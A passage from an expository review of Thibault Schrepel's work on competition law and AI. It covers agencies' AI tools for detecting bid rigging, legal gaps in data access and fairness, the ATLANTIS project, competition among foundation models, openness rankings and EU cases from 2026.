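Fernandez says that BRAVA's success rate often reaches 99% and never falls below 90%, but doesn't define success. Even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms if few bids are rigged. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 bids are rigged, and a tool classifies 95% of both rigged and honest bids correctly. It will flag 1,900 rigged bids and 4,900 honest ones, so 72% of its flags will be wrong.

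In this invented example, the tool finds 95% of rigged bids (its recall), but only 28% of the bids it flags are rigged (its precision). Some agencies reported both measures in the 2026 survey, and an investigator deciding whom to raid needs them much more than an overall success rate. Fernandez does list false positives among the challenges. Better statistics also can't change the fact that the CNMC can train and test BRAVA only on cartels it knows about, and those it has never caught may behave differently.

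It is unclear how much BRAVA has added to enforcement. *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (OECD, 2026), a CNMC staff paper, reports more than €414 million in bid-rigging fines since 2021. It doesn't say how many of those cases involved BRAVA, and the food-supply fines make up less than 1% of the total.

### Other tools and their critics

Other agencies use AI for different tasks. In *Computational Antitrust: Evidence From 25 Antitrust Agencies* (2025), Schrepel describes a Greek system that searches the metadata of emails seized in dawn raids. The system estimates the likelihood that two companies wrote to each other, and investigators can add what they know when it fails to match an address to a company. France's competition authority has a system that answers ordinary-language questions about its case database. It retrieves relevant documents, and a language model uses them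 to write an answer.

Poland's agency investigates dark patterns, which are website designs that manipulate consumers, and has measured people's eye movements and brain activity to see how the designs affect them. McClimont (2025) reports in *AI ubiquitous in global antitrust enforcement, report finds* that the agency also tested GPT-4 on websites and found that its results largely agreed with those of human analysts. All 25 agencies in that year's survey said they used AI in some form. But these agencies had volunteered to write about computational tools, so the survey can't show how common AI is among agencies that didn't respond.

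Some of the strongest doubts come from agencies. Brazil's authority told the project that institutional problems were holding back Cerebro, its tool for finding bid rigging. The authority struggled to explain complex economic evidence to judges, and the specialists it borrowed from other agencies often left for better jobs. McClimont also reports that Canada's Competition Bureau was wary of the limitations and security risks of outside companies' language models. In *Antitrust by Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2021) expected agencies to need machine learning as markets became more complex, but warned that they would need skilled staff and public trust to use it well.

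At the launch of the 2025 report, the OECD's Despina Pachnou asked how a small agency should divide its money between digital tools and ordinary cases. Her colleague Antonio Capobianco pointed out that most tools dealt with cartels and bid rigging, and asked why agencies didn't apply them to mergers or abuse of dominance.

Part of the reason is that governments already hold records of public tenders, and bids are numbers that software can easily compare. Predatory innovation, the subject of Schrepel's doctorate, leaves no such public record.

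Schrepel worries about the same imbalance, which he calls "algorithmic capture". An agency with a good tool for detecting rigged bids may pursue more bid-rigging cases and neglect equally harmful conduct that is harder to detect by computer. News monitoring, which Chile and Colombia use to find leads, may reduce the risk, but it depends on journalists noticing the conduct first.

### Two gaps in the law

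In 2026, Schrepel argued that the law had not kept up with competition agencies' use of AI. His post on a Wolters Kluwer blog, *Competition Agencies Compute. The Law Still Assumes They Read*, identifies one gap in the rules on collecting data and another in the rules on using it.

Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main regulation on enforcing competition law, lets the Commission request information necessary for an investigation. The ECN+ Directive of 2019 strengthened national agencies' powers. Lawmakers wrote both with requests for particular documents in mind, but an AI tool may need a large and continuous supply of data. If an agency asks for every price a company has charged over ten years, it may be unclear whether all of them are necessary. The company may also object that the request exposes business secrets or personal data, or forces it to incriminate itself. Schrepel thinks that under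 the present rules, agencies can't get the data they need and it is unclear what companies can refuse to provide.

BRAVA avoids much of this conflict because it relies on procurement records, but CNMC staff still want the law to guarantee competition authorities direct access to national procurement databases. Schrepel and Ribera Martinez likewise found that poor access to data held agencies back more than technical difficulty did.

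The other gap concerns fairness. A model can reproduce biases in its training data, and companies can't examine the choices that led an agency's software to flag their market. EU authorities must also give reasons for their decisions, which is difficult if an important step came from a model that nobody can fully explain. The EU's AI Act adds duties for some uses of AI, but Schrepel says it leaves open questions about agencies using AI against private companies.

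Explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP solve only part of this. Schrepel wrote in 2025 that their explanations may be "performative", because they rationalize a result afterwards without showing what caused it. Even with a perfect account of the model, a judge would still have to decide whether the firms colluded. Three losing bids might be close together because of collusion, or because the firms all bought materials from the same supplier.

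In 2021, Schrepel argued that computation could be more transparent than human judgment, since people choose how to build the tools. He is now more cautious, and accepts that a complete technical record may mean little to anyone except specialists.

### ATLANTIS

Schrepel's ATLANTIS project at VU Amsterdam, which runs from 2026 to 2031, takes its name from letters in "computational antitrust". The European Research Council is funding it with a €2 million Consolidator Grant, which supports researchers who are building up their own teams. VU Amsterdam announced the award on 9 December 2025 in *ERC Consolidator Grant for Thibault Schrepel*.

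It has three strands, which Schrepel describes in *Three fully funded PhD positions in Competition Law and AI*:

- **Accuracy:** whether the EU should change Regulation 1/2003 and the ECN+ Directive so that agencies can collect the data their tools need without violating companies' rights.
- **Fairness:** how agencies can limit bias and explain their AI tools, and what standard of proof courts should apply to AI-generated evidence.
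- **Sustainability:** how agencies should organize themselves to keep using these tools over the long term.

Schrepel advertised three four-year doctoral posts starting on 1 December 2026. Two are for lawyers, one working on accuracy and the other on fairness. The third is for a researcher with computational skills, who will record which data the agencies collect, test their AI systems for bias and develop better ways to explain the results. A postdoctoral researcher in institutional economics will join about a year later. The team also plans three annual workshops and a final conference.

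Schrepel's texts differ on how urgent the problem is. In mid-2025, he described the technical challenges as normal growing pains. *Sustainability, trust and accuracy throughout computational antitrust*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, warns that the whole field is "poised to collapse" without legal reform. In a more moderate 2026 post, he defends the tools as faster and, if agencies use them well, more accurate, but warns that courts could annul decisions based on them. He cites no decision that a court has annulled for this reason, so the moderate position is easier to defend.

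ATLANTIS will rely on the Stanford network for interviews and data from agencies. That gives the researchers unusual access, but they will be assessing organizations whose cooperation they need. The planned bias tests cover only AI systems that agencies have documented publicly, so they leave out the systems that companies would find hardest to challenge.

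## From digital markets to artificial intelligence (2022 to 2026)

While studying how competition agencies use AI, Schrepel also began to write about competition among the companies that sell it. The website he has run since his student days shows this change.

### The Network Law Review

In *Hello, Network Law Review!*, Schrepel recalls founding Le Concurrentialiste in April 2012, as a student in Paris, and choosing the name in about a minute on a walk through the Marais. At first the site was entirely in French and covered only competition law. Ten years later it had 16,000 subscribers, and he renamed it the Network Law Review. The announcement is undated, but it appears in the site's archive between his reading list for April 2022 and a post of 30 May.

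Some of his reasons were practical. The articles were now in English, and foreigners found the old name hard to pronounce. The articles had also expanded to cover blockchain, AI and technology law. "Network" reflected his newer belief that lawyers should study laws in relation to one another, because each law changes how people behave and who takes part in a market.

Schrepel is still editor-in-chief of Network Law Review. Its *Editorial board* lists three other editors and 25 board members, including Nicolas Petit and Jason Potts, who have both written papers with him. The review publishes four free issues a year. Under its *Instructions for Authors*, outside reviewers assess research articles, but only the editorial team assesses commentary. In November 2026, the review counted 563 publications since 2012 and over 18,000 subscribers.

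### Complexity-minded antitrust

The idea of law as a network comes from complexity science, the study of systems in which many interacting parts adapt to one another. Schrepel and Petit, a professor at the European University Institute, brought it to competition law in *Complexity-Minded Antitrust*, which they posted in 2022 and published in the Journal of Evolutionary Economics in February 2023. Many economic models describe a market that settles into a stable state, whereas complexity economists such as W. Brian Arthur study markets that keep changing, often because an early lead, perhaps gained by luck, makes a product more attractive. In these markets, current market shares are a poor measure of how hard firms are competing. Uncertainty is a better one, since a leader that can't be sure of keeping its customers has to keep improving. If the leader signs a contract that stops phone makers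 from installing a rival's app, it is less likely to lose customers and competition weakens, even if no price has risen. But uncertainty about rivals is hard to measure, because a firm may be just as uncertain about unrelated things, such as energy prices.

### Criticism of the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and it puts heavier duties on systems in riskier areas such as health and education. Schrepel (2022), in *A proposal to improve the European AI Act*, feared that the draft would repeat the mistakes of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He cited an estimate that a third of mobile apps had disappeared when the GDPR took effect. He proposed reserving the strictest duties for companies that both work in a high-risk sector and use a "creative" AI system.

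He used photographs to explain what he meant by "creative". In supervised learning, people train a system on pictures they have labelled "cat" or "dog", and it goes on sorting cats from dogs. A deep learning system, he said, might sort the pictures into categories nobody had chosen, some of which could be discriminatory. But deep learning can also be supervised. "Deep" refers to the many layers of a neural network, and engineers often train such networks on labelled data.

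Predictable systems can also do harm. A program that has learned from a company's past bias against women will consistently reject female applicants. Schrepel later distinguished between systems with little randomness in their output and systems with a lot. This terminology is better, but the hiring program would still be subject to the lighter rules.

He returned to the Act in October 2023 with a working paper, *Decoding the AI Act*, and revised his analysis after the EU settled the final text. In *What competition experts should know about the AI Act*, his introduction to the paper in the Network Law Review, he warned competition lawyers that knowing the Digital Markets Act was no longer enough. One reason he gave was that the national authorities that check compliance with the AI Act can inspect training data and sometimes source code, and every year they must give competition agencies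 any information that might interest them. An agency could therefore learn about a company's systems without first suspecting it of anything.

He worries more about the Act's other effects. The Act treats some AI tools for investigating crimes as high-risk, and several countries, including Germany, treat bid rigging as a crime. Agencies there would face extra duties when they use AI against one of the most harmful kinds of cartel. Companies must also share technical records with importers and distributors, and competitors could use these records to follow each other's plans. Small firms must meet nearly all the same requirements as large ones. The final Act lets them file simpler technical documentation, but Schrepel found no other such relief among the core requirements for high-risk systems.

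### Why a leading model might pull ahead

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used to build many products. In *Competition Between AI Foundation Models* (2023), which appeared seven months after ChatGPT, Schrepel and MIT professor Alex "Sandy" Pentland asked whether a few companies would come to control such models. They later published a version in the journal *Industrial and Corporate Change*.

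Their answer is based on a feedback loop. When people use a chatbot, its maker can use their requests to improve it, which attracts more people. More users also bring in money, which pays for advertising and for exclusive data from sites such as Reddit. The maker of a popular model also finds partners more easily, such as search companies that want to build the model into their engines. Companies that already have billions of users for another product start with an advantage. The loop's strength depends on the kind of model.

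| Kind of model | Who can use it | Strength of the loop | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public, such as ChatGPT | Anyone online | Strong | Each extra user teaches the model less |
| Ecosystem | One group, such as the firms in an industry | Moderate | The model transfers poorly to other industries |
| Personal | One person or organization | Weak | Adjusting it to one user does little for the next |

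Diminishing returns, the limit in the first row, may not help a rival that cannot reach users. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot's quality rises by one point whenever its number of users doubles. A leader with 64 million users is then six points ahead of a rival with one million. If each gains another million, the rival improves by a full point and the leader by about 0.02, so the gap narrows. But if new users all choose the better chatbot, the leader can double to 128 million and go seven points ahead.

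Schrepel and Pentland saw other developments that could help smaller companies. Researchers were finding ways to train good models on less data, and open-source projects were multiplying. Training costs were also falling, though Schrepel and Pentland could not tell whether they would fall far enough. They expected large companies to become dominant first and smaller ones to reach similar quality later. By then, the large companies might have locked in their customers and could remain dominant without having the best model.

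They therefore advise agencies to concentrate on general public models and look for conduct that keeps rivals away from users, such as exclusive contracts, tying and broken compatibility, the subject of Schrepel's doctorate. Agencies should spend less effort on prices and on access to large datasets. They also propose that the law require major companies to run automated audits that raise an alert when a model's output exceeds set limits.

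Schrepel and Pentland's advice on data is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. They call access to unique datasets "critical" and give the example of YouTube, whose video transcripts Google can keep for itself. A rival could have plenty of users and still lack those transcripts. Yet they don't recommend data sharing as a remedy, even after an agency has found an infringement.

Schrepel and Pentland also want to let "open source and open access" companies cooperate without risking cartel fines. The EU exempts some research agreements between competitors, but only if the partners together hold no more than 25% of the market. Their proposal would remove that limit for these companies. By "open access" they mean that outsiders can use a model through an API, an interface for other software, while the model itself stays secret. The exemption is meant to help challengers, but read literally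 it would also cover OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which they give as an example of open access.

Schrepel and Pentland base these proposals on a principle they call "innovation first": governments should restrict innovation only to deal with existing, documented risks, and only fundamental rights should outrank innovation. They urge policymakers to resist "AI doomsayers and dominant market players", and suspect that big companies ask for regulation to raise their rivals' costs. They may be right about the companies, but their paper never discusses the catastrophe that some people fear, and a government that waits for documented harm can't prevent a disaster that has no smaller precedent.

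### Measuring openness

In 2024, Schrepel argued that agencies looking at computing costs, talent and partnerships had missed the influence of licences on competition. In *A New Measure For GenAI Competition*, he introduced a working paper on the subject, written with the economist Jason Potts. A licence determines who can use a model, what they can build with it, and whether they can obtain its code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Open licences help other developers make competing models and help businesses build products on existing ones. Users can also fork an open model, which means copying it and developing the copy separately, so they can leave with the model if its owner starts to exploit them. Schrepel therefore thinks openness deals with most antitrust concerns by itself.

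The two researchers thought existing rankings paid too much attention to technical features, so they added legal, economic and social ones. Schrepel makes a similar complaint about the AI Act, which relaxes some duties for open-source models if the public can use and modify them and see their weights. He would also ask whether outside contributors get credit, share in revenue and have a way to settle disputes.

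They used a spectrum of openness to compare the leading models of 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemini, Mistral's 8x7B and Midjourney's V6. The journal version, *Measuring the openness of AI foundation models* (2025), reports "significant differences" from earlier rankings. Those differences don't show that the new ranking is better. A stronger test would be whether high-scoring models later give rise to more competitors.

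A different index suggests that companies have since become more secretive. Liang and Bommasani (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when Midjourney scored 14. Transparency is only one part of openness, and the 2025 index added new indicators and new companies, so some of the fall may come from a harder test.

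In January 2024, Schrepel also began *A Database of Antitrust Initiatives Targeting Generative AI* (Schrepel, 2024), a public list compiled with two students, Abdullah Yerebakan and Nikoletta Baladima. It was still receiving updates in March 2026. The list includes initiatives that only mention generative AI, so counting its entries would overstate the amount of enforcement.

### The market in late 2026

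Others expected concentration for a different reason. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) pointed to economies of scale and scope. A company that can spread the enormous cost of training a model over many customers and products has lower costs for each. If they are right, fair access to users won't be enough for newcomers to compete, because they would first have to pay for a comparable model. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in its *AI Foundation Models technical update report*, also thought the market might develop "winner-takes-all" dynamics.

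Schrepel's forecast is closer to theirs than his enthusiasm for open models suggests. In the abstract of an undated talk, *The competitive battleground between foundation models*, he expected the field to narrow to "just a couple models". He thought regulators had a better chance of keeping a few large companies competing than of preserving many small ones.

By 2026 a few companies did have most of the business, at least in AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy. The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the world market in May in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). Of the three, only Google had a huge user base before the AI boom. Microsoft and Amazon also had one but are outside the top three. Existing customers therefore seem to have mattered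 less than Schrepel and Pentland expected.

Open models have meanwhile become much stronger. In *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, the NTIA, a US government agency, had considered open weights unlikely to change the advanced end of the industry much, because of the computing power required. But OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, as a challenger to the best frontier model. Rivals are now close in quality, but most users are still with the leaders, which is roughly what Schrepel and Pentland predicted. This doesn't prove that their feedback loop is the cause, since high computing costs could produce the same pattern.

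A large combined share also does not show that the three have stopped competing with each other. In November 2026, Schrepel and Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law and Economics introduced a special issue of the Network Law Review on what authorities should measure in digital markets. Reviews of both dominance and mergers in these markets often begin with market shares.

The largest current dispute involves Hugging Face, an open platform where developers share models. Schrepel and Pentland named it as a leader of the open-source ecosystem in 2023, and the chipmaker Nvidia has now agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that the US Justice Department is making inquiries and that European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep the site open to other companies' hardware. Hugging Face has annual revenue of only $150 million, so the purchase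 would normally escape EU merger review.

Nvidia could steer developers towards its own chips even if every model on the site kept its open licence. Schrepel's view that openness solves most antitrust problems doesn't account for this. Bologa also quotes the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who warn that market power in AI would raise the price of AI while lowering displaced workers' wages. Schrepel and Pentland had advised agencies to spend little effort looking for price-related practices.

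### Cornell Tech and regulation that adapts

Schrepel co-edited the book *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* in 2024. In May 2025, he helped host a workshop in Hong Kong that led to a special issue on the law, technology and economics of AI. He taught a course with nearly the same title at Cornell Tech in early 2026. He described it on Bluesky as an intensive course for students of law, business and computer science.

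During the same stay in New York, he presented a framework for adaptive AI regulation at Columbia Law School, an idea he and Pentland had sketched in 2023. To protect traffic to publishers' websites, for example, lawmakers might require chatbots to cite their sources. They would announce a traffic target and deadline in advance, publish the measurements, and then strengthen or repeal the rule depending on the result. Schrepel thinks the AI Act doesn't allow this, because the European Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses on its own, but not the duties attached to them.

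In the United States, he argued, such rules had become more necessary after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Congress can no longer count on agencies to update vague wording. It could write the goals and thresholds into the law instead, but legislators would first have to agree on what success means, which is often what they disagree about most.

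### The Competition System

Schrepel also writes a newsletter, The Competition System, in which he checks legal texts against large collections of laws and judgments. In *Heeere's the Digital Fairness Act!*, Schrepel (2026) examined the consumer law that the Commission proposed on 11 November. He counted six ways to enforce its single article on addictive design, some of them through the AI Act, and 88 national bodies that could be involved. He acknowledges that no company would face all six. In 2023 he had opposed a single AI regulator, arguing that companies could capture it more easily than several, and had wanted a council to coordinate the different agencies. He now objects that the proposal doesn't specify who would lead when several enforcers can act against the same feature.

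A week earlier he had written about *Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher sued over Google's Gemini chatbot, which finds press articles on the web and summarizes them. On 3 November, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court but doesn't decide the case, proposed that such summaries fall under publishers' rights if either the chatbot got around measures that block automated copying or its answer resembles the article so closely that readers no longer need the original.

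Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, searched the 239 points of Szpunar's opinion for statements about the market and had a second person repeat the search without seeing his results. He found 34 such statements, including the claim that individual licensing would be costly, and 18 cited no source. The count is less damaging than it sounds, because Schrepel himself says several of the statements are standard, and because a copyright opinion is not a market study.

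He criticizes one of them much more strongly. Szpunar wrote that publishers would have "a strong bargaining position", since chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel compares what each side would lose without an agreement. Google uses the same bots for its chatbot and its search engine, as Szpunar had noted a few points earlier, so a publisher that blocks them may also vanish from search results. A publisher that gets 60% of its readers from search could lose more than half its audience, while Google could summarize another newspaper. Five competition authorities had examined negotiations between publishers and Google, but Szpunar cited none of them.

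Under Szpunar's proposal, publishers could leave their sites open and still sue when a chatbot's answer closely resembled an article. But the claim would fail if the answer gave the same facts in different words, and blocking access would then be their only defence.

Schrepel's sympathies seem to have moved from small AI developers to publishers since his paper with Pentland. In 2023 they wanted an exception to data ownership and privacy laws, so that companies could train models on publicly available material without paying licence fees that only the largest could afford. In *Like Company* the weaker party is instead the publisher, and the 2023 exception would have taken away its right to charge for training.
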